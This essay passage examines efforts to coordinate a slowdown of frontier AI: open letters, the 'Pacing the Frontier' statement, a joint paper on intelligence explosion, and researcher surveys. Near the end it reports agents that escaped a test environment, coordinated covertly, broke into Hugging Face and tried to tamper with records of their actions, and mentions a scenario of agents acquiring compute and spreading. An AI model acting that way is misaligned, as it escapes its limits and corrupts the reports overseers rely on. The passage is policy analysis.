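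Some safety work also protects a company's lead. Anthropic is using part of its delay to make its weights harder to steal, and a successful theft could erase an American company's advantage overnight. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, even though the group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

Amodei would also keep American controls on exports to China, and thezvi agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain Chinese developers. These measures could prolong the lead but make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the September essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep America dominant. The two governments have nonetheless agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which would let them exchange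 warnings without first settling the dispute over chips.

Bessent's claim that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead leaves little room for slowing down unilaterally, even for a few months. Someone who thinks an American company could also lose control of its AI has a reason to give up part of the lead to work on safety, and would want to know how much each month of delay reduces the risk.

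## Open letters, joint papers and surveys

A developer that offers to wait if its rivals wait needs some idea of whether they would accept. Public statements are an easy way to find out. People who sign an open letter state a view or make a request, but unlike a company that makes a commitment, they don't agree to do anything themselves, so a signer could start training a larger model without breaking a promise.

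### Why say publicly what everyone already thinks?

Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Researchers can all privately hold the same opinion without their agreement being common knowledge.

Suppose Ana and Ben lead training at rival companies. Both would like a three-week delay, but each will ask for one only if they think the other is at least 50% likely to ask too. Ana has heard that most people in Ben's position favour a delay, so she thinks there is a 90% chance that he does. But Ben will ask only if he expects her to ask, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that he expects this. That makes the chance that he wants a delay and asks for it 36%, so she keeps quiet, and Ben does too because he reasons the same way.

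Now suppose both sign a public letter in favour of such delays. Ana sees Ben's name and knows he can see hers. If her two estimates rise to 95% and 70%, she puts the chance that Ben will ask at about 67%, and she speaks up. She already suspected that Ben agreed with her, so the letter mainly changed her estimate of what he expected from her.

This works because Ana and Ben are in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, both could sign the letter and then carry on racing. Even in a stag hunt, arguing with a manager about a delay is harder than wanting one.

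### Five statements

The Future of Life Institute, which also organised the 2017 Asilomar conference, published a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause and another in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Employees of AI companies followed in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In September, 22 researchers made a longer argument about automated AI research, led by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

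| Statement | Main request | Who signed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk | No leading developer paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Britain held an AI safety summit |
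| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban its development until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Tens of thousands of people, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton | The companies carried on |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Develop the means to slow down | 1,386 employees of AI companies by September | Some companies let evaluators in, but no government agreed to pace AI |
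| Joint paper, September 2026 | Monitor automated AI research and prepare to limit it | 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic | No clear result yet |

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement, which made no specific request of them, but did not sign either of the letters calling for a halt. Readers can learn more about what signers want from a precise request, but powerful people have more reason not to sign one. Readers should therefore consider what each signer would lose if the request were granted.

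Some prominent people in AI also reject the premise of the superintelligence statement. Gizmodo reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd".

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July statement appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Its argument is short:

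1. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.
2. If they succeed, AI may advance faster than people can understand or control it.
3. Society may therefore need a way to buy time.
4. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist.

The signers ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't list the tools, but Pachocki's later proposal for limits based on perplexity would probably count as a technical tool, and an agreement on who may inspect a company's training runs as a governance tool.

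They also don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, said they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, but not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The US government was already slowing some releases when the statement appeared. Nolan reports that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. The government could therefore delay a particular American model, but it had few published rules for doing so and no agreement that would delay a Chinese one.

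#### Who signed, and how many

akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which a GitHub user made on 28 July, the day of publication, lists 1,134 signers. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, which left only 18 from everywhere else. By 19 September the total had risen by 22%, to 1,386. The later signers included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

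Since so many names appeared on the first day, the organisers probably collected most of them in advance. This protects the first people to sign from standing alone in public while they wait for colleagues to join. An assurance contract offers similar protection.

The total is weak evidence of what share of each company agrees. Google has far more employees than Anthropic, so its 191 signers are a much smaller share of its staff. The signers also include recruiters, salespeople and programme managers, so the total is not a count of researchers.

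In the July copy, 267 people, or almost 24%, signed anonymously. They may have worried about their managers, future employers or abuse online. Their signatures show that support went beyond the people named, but they do less to create common knowledge, because Ana can't tell whether Ben is one of the anonymous signers at his company and he can't prove to her that he is.

Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, which probably made it easier for their staff to sign. Their signatures don't amount to company endorsements, and the website says that all comments are personal and don't necessarily represent an employer's views.

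#### What the signers disagree about

By September, 100 signers had added comments, and many of them disagree with each other.

| Question | One signer's view | Another signer's view |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI already advancing too fast? | Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic thinks the pace is not dangerous yet | Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic calls the present course "insane and suicidal" |
| Who should act first? | John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government steps in | Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now |
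| What about China? | Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants America to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance | Michael Thiessen of Google thinks China has shown that it wants to cooperate on safety |
| Could pacing do harm? | Danny Sawyer of Google thinks it could do more harm than good without proper care | Luke Bennett of Anthropic sees nothing to lose from slowing down together |

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines both signed the text despite reservations. Achiam isn't sure that automated AI research is the right thing to pace, and Drago worries that many proposals for a slowdown would leave control of AI in a few hands. Dawn Song, an AI research executive at Meta, explains how people with such different views can support the same text. She calls pacing a potentially extreme measure that may never be necessary, but that nobody could safely invent during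 a crisis.

The signers therefore agree that the option should exist, but on little else. Their agreement is enough to justify research on measuring progress and checking compliance, which may take years. It doesn't settle when to use the resulting tools, and Hadfield and Edwards-Appell might disagree about whether to use them as soon as they are ready.

Schulman said he signed partly to help create common knowledge that AI companies may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped that people at all the companies, in China as well as America, would see that the others also wanted to slow down. The statement could show this only about the American companies, where nearly all the signers worked. A letter from researchers in 34 countries followed in October 2026, but signers from many countries help with this problem only if some of them work for the Chinese developers.

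Chinese readers may also doubt the signers' motives, so a statement can be common knowledge in two countries but believed in only one. When American executives called for pacing in September, the response from China was to call it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

### The joint paper on automated research

"Pacing the Frontier" asserts, without giving evidence, that automated research could dramatically speed up AI progress. Chan and colleagues argue that this could happen because better AI systems do more and faster research, which produces still better systems, and so on. They call the result an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of progress into months or less.

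Whether the process speeds up or fades depends largely on *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1, but slows if *r* is below 1 because new ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

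In a simple version of this model, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the speed of progress by 2 to the power 1 − 1/*r*. With *r* = 1.5, that is about 1.26, so ten doublings make progress ten times as fast. With *r* = 0.8, each doubling slows progress by about 16%. Chan and colleagues cite one study that estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would reach ten times today's pace within about 18 months of full automation.

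Several limits could hinder an explosion. AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. Training can take three months or more, some tasks may resist automation, and in fields such as biology AI may have to wait for slow real-world results. The paper describes the evidence on these limits as mixed and sometimes indirect, and says that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to start an explosion.

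The paper proposes that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their training methods improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. The spending breakdown would help to estimate *r*. The paper also calls on officials to develop ways of limiting an intelligence explosion and to prepare society for its effects. These plans must be ready before progress accelerates, because ordinary lawmaking would then be too slow.

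Several of the 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, work for companies that already hold much of this information. The companies publish some of it, such as Anthropic's estimate that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. They could publish more without waiting for a law, though Anthropic would object that some of the figures could help its rivals go faster.

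### What surveys add

An open letter can't show what share of researchers agree with it, because its signers are self-selected and nobody counts the people who read it and declined to sign. Surveys are designed to measure opinion across the field, but most of the people invited to take them don't respond.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals to take a survey, and 2,778 (roughly 14%) took part. The median respondent put the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5%. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, criticised the framing of the survey's questions.

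Another worry is that less concerned people gave up partway through the survey. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Even if everyone who left had been among the least concerned, the median would still have been 5%. This is a good answer about people who left early, but not about the roughly 86% who never took part.

The wording of a question can affect a survey's results more than who drops out. Aaron Scher, a co-author of the proposed treaty on superintelligence, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that researchers' median estimate in AI Impacts' work was about 10%. The 2023 survey produced that figure for a question about extinction or disempowerment through people's inability to control AI. The median was 5% when the question covered AI advances in general. Inability to control AI is only one way those advances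 could cause such an outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the total, and neither figure is a precise measure of what researchers believe.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* because they suspected that a few powerful voices dominated the public debate. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, respondents from more than 90 countries answered an open question about what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. This gives a different impression from the AI Impacts result, but the two are compatible, since someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

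Researchers who don't fear extinction may still want AI to develop more slowly. Tech Brew (2025) reported earlier survey results in which four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should develop as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed.

#### The October 2026 survey on slowing down

In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The figures match those from the technology publication Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, gives these answers about the pace of frontier AI:

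| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Slow it down | 39.2% |
| Suspend it temporarily | 15.7% |
| Keep the current pace | 25.5% |
| Other answers | 19.6% |

The first two answers add up to 54.9%. Even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 65%, so the survey can't establish that most researchers want a slower pace. Playtech.ro gives no response rate, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. All the participants had written or contributed to papers on AI, but only 21.4% came from North America, where most of the frontier developers are. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what the people who build the most capable models think.

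The survey's other results suggest that support for slowing down doesn't depend on believing that AI will escape control. Asked about the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% of respondents chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose effects on society such as concentrated power, and 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Yet more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the survey.

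Earlier surveys found less support for restraint, though they asked different people different questions. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. In AAAI's survey of 475 people for its 2025 report, about 70% opposed halting research on AGI until people could fully control it. In the October 2026 survey, only 15.7% chose a temporary halt, so opinion on stopping may have changed little, though slowing down seems much more popular.

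Researchers can also support a rule in a survey but dislike it in practice. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and most wanted research institutions to review work for possible harms before publication. A year later, many NeurIPS authors resented having to write a short statement about their own paper's impact.

A more useful survey would ask a random sample of staff at each frontier developer whether they would support a three-week delay if rivals also waited, and what percentage of their colleagues they thought would say yes. If 70% supported the delay but the average guess was 30%, publishing the result could change what people dared to propose. An independent professional society could run the survey without telling employers how each person answered.

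### Do the signers profit from the race?

The most common complaint about these statements is that many of the people who warn about the race make money from it. Musk signed the pause letter the same month he incorporated a new AI company. Almost half of the first signers of "Pacing the Frontier" worked at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Karpf makes this objection to Amodei's September essay. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, all of the proposals would benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth of what the company's employees earn for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship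 with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose its fraud.

*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, suggests that developers of open models would suffer most if the government could block models that fail safety tests. It compares Amodei's proposals to letting the makers of new drugs design approval rules so expensive that nobody can sell a generic version.

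A financial interest is a good reason to look closely at a proposal, but it doesn't show that the warning behind it is false. It may not even explain the warning, since many signers own shares in the leading companies and a slowdown would reduce what those companies could sell. But a freeze that kept every company in its present position would benefit whichever one was ahead. Outsiders can learn more by asking whom a particular rule would hurt most. Making every developer wait 60 days before using a new frontier model for research would mostly hurt the leaders, while small companies would suffer most if every developer had to buy $5 million of tests. "Pacing the Frontier" contains no such rule, so outsiders can't yet apply this test to it.

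People without shares in AI companies, including the mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society, have given similar warnings. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for help from a government, which he would presumably prefer, as long as the companies don't write the rules.

### Are the dangers exaggerated?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people overstate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. TVW quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control what information people see. LeCun has an interest in the dispute too, since he co-founded a company that takes a different approach to building AI. But some supporters of pacing share his concern, as Drago's comment shows. That concern is a reason to prefer limits that many countries and independent bodies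 can check over ones that a few companies administer.

People who doubt the risk of a takeover can also treat the incidents of 2026 as engineering errors. On this view, a properly sealed test environment would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and companies need better security more than a slower pace. The claim about the break-in is probably right. OpenAI fixed many of the flaws in its test environments within weeks, and a long-term pacing policy would not have fixed them any faster.

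A flaw in the environment explains only how the agents got out. Chan and colleagues describe roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Nobody had asked them to do this, and stronger containment would not have made them less inclined to try. More capable agents might also find flaws that the engineers missed. Axios reports that Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI and signed "Pacing the Frontier", imagines agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Nobody has observed anything like this, so the scenario is a better reason to prepare for a loss of control than to accept any particular estimate of the risk.

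### Have the letters changed anything?

The pause letter did not lead to a pause, but it did influence some politicians. In April 2023, a group of members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act replied with their own letter. They rejected some of the pause letter's more alarmist claims but agreed with its core message and called for an international summit on AI.

Britain announced an AI safety summit in June, about a week after the extinction statement. At the November meeting, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. But the British prime minister had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement appeared, so he might have called the summit without it. The signatures probably made the subject easier for politicians to raise.

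The effect of "Pacing the Frontier" is just as hard to isolate. The US Treasury secretary's claim that America can't pause was close to a refusal, and the planned US-Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents doesn't limit anyone's pace. The clearest changes came from the signers. Amodei let evaluators into Anthropic and delayed a training run, and Pachocki proposed a way to measure progress. The Hugging Face break-in could explain all of these decisions. Minutes or messages from inside the companies would be better evidence of what persuaded the signers.

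For some employees, signing may have been a first step toward leaving. Jacob Coxon, who is on the July list of signers, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. A single case is weak evidence, though, and most signers stayed in their jobs.

Google employees' 2018 letter against Project Maven, which put pressure on managers who needed them, achieved more than "Pacing the Frontier" did. "Pacing the Frontier" addressed a government that doesn't depend on its signers' work, and it didn't say what they would do if the government refused.
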